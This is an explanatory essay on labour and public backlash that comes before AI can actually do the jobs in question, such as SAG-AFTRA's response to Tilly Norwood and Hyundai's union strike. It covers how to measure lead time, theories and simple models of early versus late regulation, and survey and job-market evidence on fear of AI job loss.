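# Backlash against AI before it can do the job, and its effect on later oversight

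## What it means for a backlash to come before the capability

In September 2025 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character that no studio had cast in a film even by July 2026, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026). The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor union strikes over wages and retirement age* (2026) reported that Hyundai Motor's South Korean workers held their first full strike in ten years in August 2026, partly to win job guarantees against AI and automation, although the company planned to bring in humanoid robots only from 2028, starting with a plant in the US state of Georgia. Both groups acted before the technology could take their work. Such early action may make it easier or harder to govern the use of AI systems once they can do these jobs.

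### Backlash, competing on the job, and lead time

A backlash is organized or widespread opposition to a technology, expressed through protests, strikes, bargaining demands, lawsuits or bills. General unease in an opinion poll is not enough. A union starts a backlash when it includes a clause about robots in its wage demands, even if most of the public has never heard of those robots.

An AI system can compete for a job when it does the work well, cheaply and reliably enough that an employer would choose it over a person. A system can meet two of these conditions for years without threatening anyone's job. If software drafts good contracts cheaply but inserts a made-up clause in one out of thirty, a law firm still has to pay a lawyer to read all thirty.

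Lead time is the interval between the first organized reaction to a system and when the system starts competing with people at the job. If that interval is positive, the backlash is premature, a term that here refers only to timing.

The definition is hard to apply to a real machine because people use at least four different events as the moment a technology "arrives": a company announces a product, the company demonstrates it or something like it, a customer pays for it and puts it to work, and, often years later, employers use it cheaply and well enough to displace workers. The lead time ends only with the last of these, which gets the least press.

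The dates when a robot is unveiled, demonstrated and delivered are easily confused with the date when it can do the job, as the humanoid robot Atlas shows. On one day in January 2026, Boston Dynamics (2026), the Hyundai-owned company that makes Atlas, unveiled the product version, put a prototype on stage, and scheduled the first deliveries for the same year. WBUR (2026) reported that an engineer steered the prototype by remote control, though the company expects Atlas to move around on its own in real use. Atlas is due to work on car assembly in Georgia by 2028. None of these is the date when Atlas will fit car parts more cheaply than a person does, which nobody has announced. Norwood's early appearances were also demonstrations. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the clips contained only monologues to the camera, which left open whether the character could play a scene with anyone else.

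### A worked example

A hypothetical example is a robot that picks orders in warehouses. Its maker announces it in March 2027 and shows it on stage that September. In December 2027 the warehouse workers' union demands that no robot enter a building without the union's consent. A first customer rents ten of the robots in June 2028. In January 2031 the robot becomes cheaper than a human picker at the same error rate, and warehouses stop replacing pickers who leave.

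| Event taken as the robot's arrival | Date | Months from the union's demand to the event |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2027 | −9 |
| Demonstration | September 2027 | −3 |
| First paid use | June 2028 | +6 |
| Use at a cost and quality that displaces people | January 2031 | +37 |

The union's backlash has a lead time of 37 months, because the robot does not compete with workers on the warehouse floor until January 2031. Someone who counts from the announcement instead will think the union was slow to react.

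That date depends on the cost of picking each item. Suppose a human picker costs the employer $24 an hour and picks 100 items in that time, so each item costs 24 cents. In June 2028 the robot costs $20 an hour, including rent, power and repairs, but picks only 50 items. Each item then costs 40 cents, and the first customer pays the extra in order to learn. By January 2031 the robot costs $14 an hour and picks 70 items, or 20 cents each, which makes it cheaper than the human picker.

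The robot is not cheaper everywhere, though. In a region where pickers cost $15 an hour, a human pick costs 15 cents, which is still less than the robot's, so the lead time there is longer. If the union persuades the legislature to require a human attendant beside every robot, at $24 an hour, the robot's hourly cost rises to $38 and each item costs about 54 cents, so the robot is no longer competitive anywhere. A backlash can thus lengthen its own lead time, which makes it hard to say afterwards how early it was.

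The gap between backlash and capability is also hard to measure in live disputes, because its end date lies in the future. Hyundai's union made its first organized objection in January 2026, when it warned that no robot could enter a worksite without an agreement between union and management (The Korea Times, 2026). The robots' first use in a factory was planned for roughly two years after that. Real competition with car workers is presumably further off, but any figure is a forecast.

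### What AI can do in December 2026

Some AI systems do work. Whether they can do what is asked of them now depends on the job, and sometimes on the task within it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI, says that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, where objects and people are not in fixed places. It makes an exception for autonomous vehicles, which have reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records. A taxi driver who protests against driverless cars in 2026 is therefore in a different position from a car worker who protests against a humanoid robot, because the driver can already see driverless cars on the road.

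The Remote Labor Index is probably the best single measure of AI's ability to do work on a computer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. This comes close to measuring whether AI can compete with workers on quality, since the evaluators ask what a paying client would accept. The Decoder reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in all, and that the top score rose from 2.5 percent at launch to 16.1 percent about eight months later, in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Fable 5 was tested. Developers have released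 newer models since.

In July, the best agent still fell short on five projects in six and matched or beat a professional on the sixth. This average is a poor guide to any one trade. AI can already compete with an illustrator whose usual commissions resemble the projects it handles well, but perhaps not with an architect. Much of a job also consists of finding out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very good result would not imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

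Each case needs its own date for when that system could do that job. In the same month, AI may be able to drive a taxi but not yet play a film role.

### Threats to livelihood and threats to identity

People who react early also react to different things. *An Integrated Threat Theory of Prejudice*, by the social psychologists Stephan and Stephan, offers a useful way to distinguish these reactions. Their theory, which tried to explain why groups of people come to dislike one another, originally had four parts: realistic threats, symbolic threats, anxiety about dealing with the other group, and negative stereotypes. Later versions folded anxiety and stereotypes into the two kinds of threat.

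A realistic threat is a perceived danger to income, jobs, safety or power. A symbolic threat is a perceived danger to identity, status or values, such as what it means to be an actor or a nurse. "Realistic" refers to the kind of harm people fear, not to whether the fear is well founded, so a worker can feel a realistic threat from a robot that will never work. *Intergroup Threats* (Stephan and Stephan, 2016) defines realistic threats as those in which a group *perceives* a danger of tangible harm from outsiders, and it includes harms ranging from economic loss and theft to embarrassment and feeling inept.

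Researchers have since applied the distinction between realistic and symbolic threat to machines. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, studied whether robots that seem more autonomous also seem more threatening to people's resources and safety, and to human identity. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* studied patients' willingness to accept medical AI. It measured realistic threat by asking people how far they agreed that AI would make it harder for medical graduates to find jobs, and symbolic threat by asking whether AI would fail to recognize the uniqueness of the patient's own condition.

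The theory fits robots imperfectly because it was about groups of people, and a robot has no group interests and does not bargain. Hyundai's union, explaining its objection, spoke of "capitalists who seek to maximize profits", which suggests that it saw the owners as the outsiders. This matters for a realistic threat to jobs, because workers who fear how their employer will use a machine may want a say in that use, while workers who fear the machine itself may want it gone.

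The two threats are also hard to separate cleanly in practice. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists jobs, energy and human existence among the things under realistic threat from AI, and human uniqueness, values and autonomy among those under symbolic threat, but its measures of perceived harm and of support for bans combine the two, as do strikes and bills.

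Objections can also be divided into those based on performance and those based on principle, whichever side of the first distinction they fall on. A performance-based objection is that the system does the work badly, so it should fade as the system improves. A principle-based objection is to a machine doing the work at all, however well. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle 'AI actor' Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) quotes at length SAG-AFTRA's statement on Norwood, which combines nearly all of these kinds of objection. The union feared for performers' livelihoods, a realistic threat. It objected that the character had "no life experience to draw from", which is symbolic and a matter of principle. It also said that audiences were not interested in watching such content, a claim about performance that a single hit film could refute.

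### Early does not mean wrong

A backlash can be premature and still be correct, because "premature" here means only that it came before the capability. In the warehouse example, the union's fear came true after 37 months. If the union had waited for proof, its members would already have been leaving when negotiations opened.

A backlash can also be early and mistaken. Suppose the robot never gets below 30 cents an item and the maker gives up in 2029. The lead time never ends, because the capability never arrives. The union has then traded away, say, part of a pay rise for protection it didn't need, and its leaders will find it hard to explain why they made that trade.

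The third possibility is that the backlash comes early but targets the wrong danger. This gets less attention and may be the most common. The union correctly expects the robots to change its members' lives, and it bargains over job losses. When the robots arrive, few pickers lose their jobs, but the robots' cameras record how fast every person in the building works, and managers use the recordings to set quotas, which the union had not prepared for.

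Real cases are hard to sort into these groups because a warning that works prevents the harm that would have shown it was right. If the attendant law from the example keeps robots out of warehouses, no pickers lose their jobs to them, and an observer in 2035 may conclude that the union panicked over nothing. People can also be right about the danger but wrong about the remedy, so the forecast and the demand should be judged separately.

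### How to tell whether later oversight got easier or harder

Later oversight means the rules, institutions, information rights and political support available to govern an AI system once it is capable. This is too broad to observe directly, but four parts of it leave evidence.

One question is whether early rules still fit once the capability arrives. Legislators and negotiators who act early must describe a system they have not seen at work, and they may describe it wrongly. For example, a rule about digital replicas, which are AI copies of actual performers, does not cover synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that correspond to no real person. Early laws on automated vehicles also differ in what they regulate. Some contain a human-operator requirement, under which a person able to intervene must be on board, while enabling laws permit the technology and set conditions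 for its use. The test of fit is whether the rule as written still controls anything that matters when applied to the capable system. By then, the rule may also have been lost to pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules.

A backlash can also produce institutions and information rights, such as a committee that meets, a duty to notify, or a regulator with staff. These can outlast the machine that prompted them. Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal after the August strikes. By the company's account in The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), they agreed to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes". This promise is a real gain for the union only if it lets the union see a deployment plan before the robots come. The strikes were also about pay and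 retirement, so the robot dispute alone may not explain the promise.

The third is credibility, which is the hardest to measure. The evidence would be whether the public, courts and legislators still take warnings from the same people seriously after the dates of their first predictions have passed. Polls capture some of this, and a simpler sign is whether lawmakers keep inviting the union to testify.

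Finally, a backlash changes who is organized. It can bring unions, professions and voters into a coalition that lasts until the technology matures. It can also lead companies or their allies to organize politically in response, which is called counter-mobilization. Membership, campaign money and votes on bills are rough measures of both.

These four need not change together. A union may win a strict rule and, in the same year, give the industry a reason to fund the union's opponents. Ten years later, the rule may be gone while those opponents remain. Assessing each of the four also means comparing it with what would have happened if nobody had objected until the system was ready, which no one can observe.

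## Why early opposition could help or hurt later oversight

Much of the disagreement about timing rests on theory. Supporters of early action cite a dilemma about controlling technology and an idea about when workers bargain best. Others would wait because they worry about false alarms, badly aimed rules, public boredom and companies that fight back.

### Control is easiest when people know least

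David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

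The argument rests on three premises: people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it widely, wide use makes other things depend on it, and that dependence makes it expensive to change. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise building systems, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, and found that mistakes were hard to correct where projects took years to complete, came in large units and needed a lot of capital and specialized infrastructure. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson puts more weight on the groups with an interest in the technology, which have formed around it by the time its harms are clear. In the warehouse example, by 2033 the company might have rebuilt its aisles for robots, let its pickers leave and promised its customers faster delivery. A union that objected only then would be asking the company to undo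 all of that.

The dilemma alone doesn't favor early action, because anyone who acts early acts in ignorance. The case for early opposition also requires that early mistakes be easier to undo than late ones. Collingridge thought people could often make that true. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable. He favored decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. A duty to report every robot a company installs fits that advice well, but a permanent ban on robots does not.

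Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, applies the argument to governments and advanced AI. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how reversible they are, and recommends steps that require fairly little today and preserve that ability. Barnett is concerned with catastrophe, not jobs, but society's dependence on AI, which Barnett thinks would be difficult to reverse, is relevant to both. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) deals more directly with work. It urges states to build the capacity to monitor how robots are changing work, and to enforce rules on them, before the disruption becomes entrenched.

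One serious objection is that late control has often worked. Parson notes that Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and regulation roughly caught up. Campaigners tended to lose at first, but the growing harm and the falling cost of controls helped them later. Parson even counts civilian nuclear power, Collingridge's prime example, as a success. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, likewise think it plausible that accidents, backlash and more visible effects will make AI easier to regulate over time.

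These successes came under favorable conditions, though. Regulators already understood exhaust fumes, and a small number of competent organizations run the world's reactors. Parson instead groups AI with loosely defined technologies whose risks are hard both to foresee and to control. Late control also works best where the harm stops soon after its cause does. Air quality improves once cars pollute less, but a picker who left the trade five years ago may never return to it.

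If places that regulated an industry's technology after deployment got about the same protection, at about the same cost, as places that regulated it before, the Collingridge dilemma would matter little in that industry. If the places that waited had to compensate companies or accept less protection, Collingridge was right that the industry's technology is harder to control once it is in use.

### Bargaining before the money is spent

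A narrower argument concerns unions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI at once, run a cheap pilot first, or wait. The firm can still change its mind until it pays the unrecoverable cost of deployment. The model leaves unions out, but it fairly plainly implies that during a pilot, a demand to slow the AI down or move it to another task costs the employer little, and the employer still needs its workers to keep production going.

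Money already spent can also weaken an employer's bargaining position, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a line of robots costs $10 million and will save $3 million a year for five years, or $15 million in all. Before buying it, the employer stands to gain $5 million and will drop the plan if the union's terms cost more than that. After buying it, the employer can't recover the $10 million and would give up nearly all of the $15 million rather than let the line stand idle. The union could therefore, in principle, win three times as much by waiting.

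A strike after installation gives workers leverage only if the line cannot run without the union's members. If it can run without them, they need to bargain before the machines are installed. The case for bargaining early is therefore strongest when machines replace people outright and weakest when they still need people to run them. Bargaining early also has a drawback, because an employer who hears the demand before buying can put the line in a plant that the union does not represent.

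Union contracts could settle much of the question of whether early opposition helps. The claim that it does would hold if unions at comparable plants won stronger terms before automation was installed than afterward, and would fail if the best terms came from strikes at plants that had already automated.

### Warnings that do not come true

Suppose a union announces in 2027 that robots will replace the warehouse workers by 2029, but in 2029 the warehouses are still full of workers. The false-alarm argument holds only if listeners then trust the union less and still distrust it in 2031, when the danger is real.

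Most of the research concerns weather and other natural hazards. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment in which people had to decide whether to salt roads against ice, some with advice from a computer aid. False alarms made up 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations to salt (64 percent) at the normal level and 38 of 56 (68 percent) at a higher level. People who got the extra false alarms trusted the advice less and were less likely to follow it, but the effect was moderate. The difference between the two levels was also small, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people respond to a source that is almost always wrong.

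Outside the laboratory, the effect is harder to find. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern United States, where tornado warnings are common. Neither the share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person would take protective action. Residents' estimates of how often warnings were false did not track the actual rate, and they believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. People are unlikely to lose trust over errors they have not noticed. However, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites evidence that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

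Staying silent can also damage credibility. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts two volcanic crises. Later observers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, even though the feared eruption did not follow, while the failure to warn people about Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia drew lasting criticism. A union that kept quiet until its members had lost their jobs would probably face similar criticism.

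It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. A tornado warning is proved right or wrong within hours, while a forecast about jobs may never clearly expire, which makes its failures harder to count. But a union, unlike a weather service, has paid opponents who count its failed forecasts and members whose wages depend on the outcome. The most useful finding here, from the eruption paper, is that compliance falls most when people hear an alert as a yes-or-no prediction that then fails. A union takes much less of that risk by asking for a contract clause that applies if the robots work than by naming a year for mass layoffs.

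A fair test would be to follow two groups, one that made a prediction with a specific date that proved wrong and one that made no such prediction, and check whether legislators listened less to the first group once AI could do the job.

### Rules for an imagined system

The misfit argument is that people who write rules early will guess wrong about the system's form and write that guess into legal definitions, and that nobody will correct it in time. Rules requiring a human operator for driverless vehicles are a test of this argument.

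This mistake is especially likely with AI. Parson observes that a single name such as "artificial intelligence" or "nanotechnology" can cover many activities with quite different risks, so a rule based on the name may restrict harmless uses and miss harmful ones. Small technical changes can also take a product outside the rule's definition, as researchers showed when they worked around clumsy bans on cloning. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, cites early attempts to regulate cyber activities as examples of overreach. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) similarly criticizes the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, for relying on categories that presume people can define and contain risk in advance. A poorly designed rule may even be worse than none if legislators believe they have dealt with the problem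 and move on.

But a rule can name an effect instead of a device. Parson's own list of successes consists largely of new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, and regulators could limit a known pollutant without understanding the latest engine. Much of the harm that workers fear from AI is also familiar: dismissal, lower pay, injury and constant monitoring. A rule that employers must give 90 days' notice before any automated system replaces staff works equally well for a robot with arms, a robot on wheels and software. The misfit argument, though a good one against rules that name a device, is therefore much weaker against rules that name an effect.

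This argument is the easiest to check. Once a system is in use, anyone can compare it with the old rule and count how many harmful and how many harmless deployments the rule covers.

### Public attention runs out

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to a social problem follows a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes eager to solve it quickly. In the third stage people realize how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the way things are. In the fourth, interest declines as some people become discouraged, others feel threatened or get bored, and a newer issue takes over. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

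Public enthusiasm for a premature backlash could fade before AI can do the job. In Downs's examples, such as poverty and racism, conditions were already bad when the public noticed. Early alarm about AI has less to sustain it, because the people it concerns still have their jobs.

Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. These problems usually hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. Driverless trucks could fit, since truck drivers are a small part of the population and everyone who buys goods might gain from cheaper freight. A system that threatened most office workers would not fit, because too many voters would feel the harm themselves.

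Downs also gives the best reply to this argument. He observed that governments create agencies and programs while interest is high, and that these almost always persist after it fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this by counting the 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Activity rose and fell in cycles, but in the policy areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak decade, it averaged 66 percent higher afterwards. Welfare had about nine changes a decade from the 1930s to the 1950s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood concede that a government can reorganize an agency without changing its policy, so these figures measure how often organizations changed, not how well they protected anyone.

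Public opinion on the environment, Downs's main example, supports the same conclusion. According to Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern*, Americans largely stopped naming pollution among the country's biggest problems but continued to support environmental protection.

Whether an early backlash helps later oversight seems to depend on what it leaves in place before people lose interest. A committee or agency created during the backlash is useful if it still has staff and a budget when the capable system appears. If only press statements remain, the decline in public attention that Downs described will have weakened oversight.

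### Companies organize as well

An early backlash can also prompt AI companies to organize against regulation. Companies facing a hostile bill hire lobbyists, fund candidates and form associations, and they may continue these efforts long after the protests end. A few firms with a great deal at stake can organize more easily than many workers who each face an uncertain loss some years away. If this argument is right, the backlash can leave its supporters facing a stronger opponent when oversight matters most.

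The argument that an early backlash draws AI companies into politics assumes that they would otherwise have stayed out. That is doubtful, because large industries usually hire lobbyists whether or not anyone has attacked them, and the groups that Parson describes form around a technology simply because they profit from it. On this view, a backlash only changes when the companies enter politics, and an early one at least comes while the industry has little money. Barnett includes the influence of AI companies among the obstacles to future restraint, but classes it as reversible, unlike most of the technical obstacles on the list.

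If backlash provokes companies into spending more on politics, that spending should jump soon after the first protests and bills, and it should rise more in the states that saw them than in similar states that did not. If companies spend more because they are growing, their political spending should follow revenue instead. The party politics of AI in the United States may eventually provide the data to test these two explanations.

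### A simple decision model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these arguments combine. A legislature must decide now whether to make a rule about an AI system that cannot yet do the job. The chance that the capability arrives is *p*. The rule imposes a burden *c* over the whole lead time, which covers enforcement and lost convenience. If the capability never arrives, the rule was pointless and imposes a further burden *w*, because it has blocked harmless uses and is hard to repeal. If the capability arrives and there is no rule, the harm is *k*.

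| | Capability arrives (chance *p*) | Capability never arrives (chance 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the rule now | *c* | *c* + *w* |
| Make no rule | *k* | 0 |

The expected cost of making the rule is *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*. The expected cost of having none is *pk*. Acting early is better when the second exceeds the first:

*pk* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p*(*k* + *w*) > *c* + *w*, and so

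*p* > (*c* + *w*)/(*k* + *w*)

With *c* = 1, *w* = 4 and *k* = 10, the threshold is 5/14, so the legislature should act if it thinks the capability has more than about a 36 percent chance of arriving. If it can reduce *w* to 1 by writing a rule that is easy to undo, such as one that expires after three years unless renewed, the threshold drops to 2/11, or about 18 percent.

The difference between the rigid and reversible rules matters most for forecasts in between. At *p* = 0.3, the expected cost is 3 with no rule, 3.8 with the rigid rule and 1.7 with the reversible rule, so waiting is better than adopting the rigid rule but worse than adopting the reversible one. Two people who agree entirely about the technology can therefore disagree about "acting early" because they have different rules in mind. In these terms, Collingridge's preference for decisions with a low control cost is a preference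 for keeping *w* small.

The model can also account for some of the earlier objections. If the rigid rule fits the real system so poorly that it prevents only half the harm, its threshold rises from 0.36 to 5/9, or about 0.56. The threshold rises by the same amount if the rule fits perfectly but legislators could still prevent half the harm by acting late at no extra cost. Both conditions weaken the case for early action because they reduce the harm that only an early rule can prevent.

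### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out reputation. If the capability never comes, the people who called for the rule may lose credibility, and that loss should be added to *w*. A loss of 3 raises the reversible rule's threshold from 0.18 to 0.36, which was the rigid rule's original threshold. An easily repealed rule is therefore not a minor mistake if its supporters staked their reputations on a prediction. However, the hazard research gives no basis for choosing 3 over 0.5, and the cases of failed warnings suggest also adding to *k* for the credibility that people lose by keeping quiet.

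It also assumes that legislators decide once, with no chance to learn. Suppose they can wait two years and find out for certain whether the capability is coming, with 1 unit of harm in the meantime if it is. With *p* at 0.5, adopting the rigid rule today has an expected loss of 3. If a later rule still carries a loss of 1, waiting has an expected loss of only 1, because the harm and the loss from the rule occur only in the half of cases where the rule is needed. But if the technology becomes entrenched during those two years and the loss from a later rule rises to 6, the expected loss from waiting is 3.5, and adopting the rigid rule today is better. In the Collingridge dilemma, the better choice depends on how fast the loss from a later rule grows compared with how much people learn by waiting.

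Economists disagree about how regulators learn about AI's harms. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if regulators can discover harms only through real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for speed is stronger when people can reverse the adoption. VoxTalks Economics' *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists the replacement of workers among the effects Gans considers hard to assess without deployment. His argument is probably the most direct challenge to early opposition, since a union that keeps every robot out also prevents regulators from seeing the robots' effects. The argument is weaker when adoption is hard to reverse, as it is once a firm has dismissed its experienced staff.

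Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks over time, and conclude that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's (2026) *Technology Speed Limits*, people learn both by using a technology, which they cannot undo, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows or wants, is a cap on how fast the firm may expand its use, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway. For the warehouse, this would mean starting with a few robots in a few buildings and adding more if the injury and job figures were acceptable, instead of choosing between a ban and unrestricted use.

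Early knowledge can also become outdated. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), on when AI developers should pause for safety research, finds that doing the research early is best if the results carry over fully to later models and research is equally productive throughout. Waiting can be better if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have lost their value by then. Similarly, what a union learns from a clumsy prototype may not apply to the machine that eventually does the job.

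The model's last omission is who bears the costs, which it adds together as if they all fell on one person. Suppose workers bear 8 of the 10 units of harm and one fifth of the costs of the rule, while the company and its customers bear the rest. For the workers, *c* is 0.2, *w* is 0.8 and *k* is 8, so they should want the rule once *p* exceeds about 0.11. For the company and its customers, *c* is 0.8, *w* is 3.2 and *k* is 2, so they should resist it until *p* reaches about 0.77. Between those two figures, the sides will disagree about the rule even if they share the same forecast, so better evidence about when the robots will arrive won't bring them together. A deal on how to share the costs might do so, such as one in which the company guarantees the pickers' wages and in return gets to start its pilot.

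## What surveys and job data show about fear of AI at work

The case for acting early depends on how likely AI is to take over the work in question. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, the workers estimated a 20 percent chance of losing their job within two years because of generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or sound on request.

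### What workers expect

That figure comes from fewer people than the size of the survey suggests. The researchers did not ask the question in the first wave. In the next four waves, they asked only people who used AI at work, and they asked everyone only in March 2026. The average answer was 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among the others.

Few people held the average view. Among workers who did not use AI on the job, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, so the rest must have averaged about 33 percent or more. This split may matter more for a backlash than the average does, because a badly frightened minority can fill a picket line, which a mildly uneasy workforce probably can't do.

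Twenty percent is also very high for a single cause. Hartley and colleagues cite a New York Fed survey in which workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the next year at 13 percent. That compounds to about 24 percent over two years, so AI alone would account for most of the job loss workers expect. Some may believe that, while others may have given a higher figure because the question named one frightening cause.

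Workers worry more about other people's jobs than about their own. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, a survey of more than 1,500 American workers by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found that 24 percent called AI a threat to their own career and 42 percent called it a threat to jobs in general. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found a wider gap among 2,632 employed adults around the start of 2026. In its survey, 27 percent agreed that AI was affecting their own job or career, and 62.9 percent agreed it was affecting the job market.

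Surveys give conflicting results on whether people who use AI fear it less. In EIG's survey, non-users were 18 percentage points more likely than users to see AI as a threat to their own career. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, users were more fearful, and their risk estimates were 3.2 points higher for every ten extra hours of weekly use. This may be partly because EIG also counts people who use a chatbot only in their private lives, whereas Hartley and colleagues looked at use on the job and compared people within the same broad occupation.

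What people use AI for seems to matter too. Among people who used AI at work, 49 percent of the less fearful half used it for writing, compared with 34 percent of the more fearful half. The more fearful half were more likely to use it for programming or technology design. People may well fear AI more when it does the central part of their job than when it tidies up their emails. The Philadelphia Fed's results are consistent with this. Information, professional and business services was the only industry group where more people agreed than disagreed that AI was affecting their own job, and construction workers disagreed most.

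### Checking the fear against job data

To see whether the feared losses were happening, Hartley and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose advertisements for programmers fall from 1,000 a month to 700 after the release of ChatGPT, while those for roofers fall from 1,000 to 800. AI can't explain all of the programmers' 30 percent drop, since advertisements for roofers fell 20 percent with hardly any AI in the trade, perhaps because interest rates rose. Subtracting the roofers' drop from the programmers' leaves 10 percentage points that AI might explain. The method works only if advertisements for the two trades would have changed at the same rate without AI. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two changed at the same rate before ChatGPT's release.

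Occupations vary in how exposed they are to AI, so the researchers compared 85 groups of occupations by degree of exposure. They used an existing score for how much of an occupation's work could be done in half the time with language models. From this they predicted what share of workers in each group would use AI, then checked whether groups with a higher predicted share did worse after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

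For every 10 points of extra predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither result was statistically significant, and chance could easily have produced either one.

These estimates rule out a collapse, but not considerable harm. They are consistent with a relative fall in postings of up to about 8 percent for every 10 points, or roughly 15 percent between two occupations 20 points apart. They also allow for a rise of up to 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate at which people become unemployed. That rate is normally about 1.1 percent, so a third more people could be becoming unemployed each month without the study detecting it.

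The result for job postings also depends on how one measures exposure to AI. When Hartley and colleagues used a score from the AI company Anthropic, postings fell by 11 percent for every 10 points of predicted use, a highly significant result. They reasonably distrust this result because the score draws on how people actually use AI, and firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use it more. But they also write in their conclusion that the null results hold under an alternative measure of exposure, which is true for layoffs but not for postings.

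Other evidence also shows little damage overall. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that employment and wages grew between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where people could make most use of Microsoft's AI assistant. This is weaker evidence than Hartley and colleagues' because it does not estimate how fast those occupations would have grown without AI.

Few workers report having lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them win a promotion or other advancement. Dixon warns in Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* that workers can't easily know whether AI caused a change in their job, since an employer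 can, for instance, stop replacing people who leave without telling anyone why.

### Losses among people starting out

Overall employment in an occupation can look healthy while employment of its newest workers falls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent in relative terms, even after the researchers allowed for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. Most of the losses were in occupations where AI does tasks instead of helping people do them, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

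The findings of Brynjolfsson and colleagues and of Hartley and colleagues can both be true. A firm that wants fewer junior staff can hire fewer of them without laying anyone off. If entry-level advertisements are a small share of an occupation's job advertisements, even a steep fall in them will barely change the total.

More recent evidence concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, combined 34.8 million US job postings with data on how much work people were giving to AI models, and inferred each company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moved with their weekly use. Job postings at companies one standard deviation more exposed than average grew 2.11 percent less over the next six months and 3.20 percent less over nine months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, an agent that writes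 software, the six-month gap was 4.73 percent. Non-senior jobs accounted for most of the gap, and the effect on senior jobs was not statistically significant.

Share prices are an indirect measure of which companies are exposed, since investors may mark a company down for reasons that also make it hire less, though Tsyvinski checked the measure against what companies said about AI in their filings and earnings calls. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict fewer job postings once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents. If that is right, studies built around the release of ChatGPT may have found so little because a chatbot mostly helps with an assignment, while an agent can complete it.

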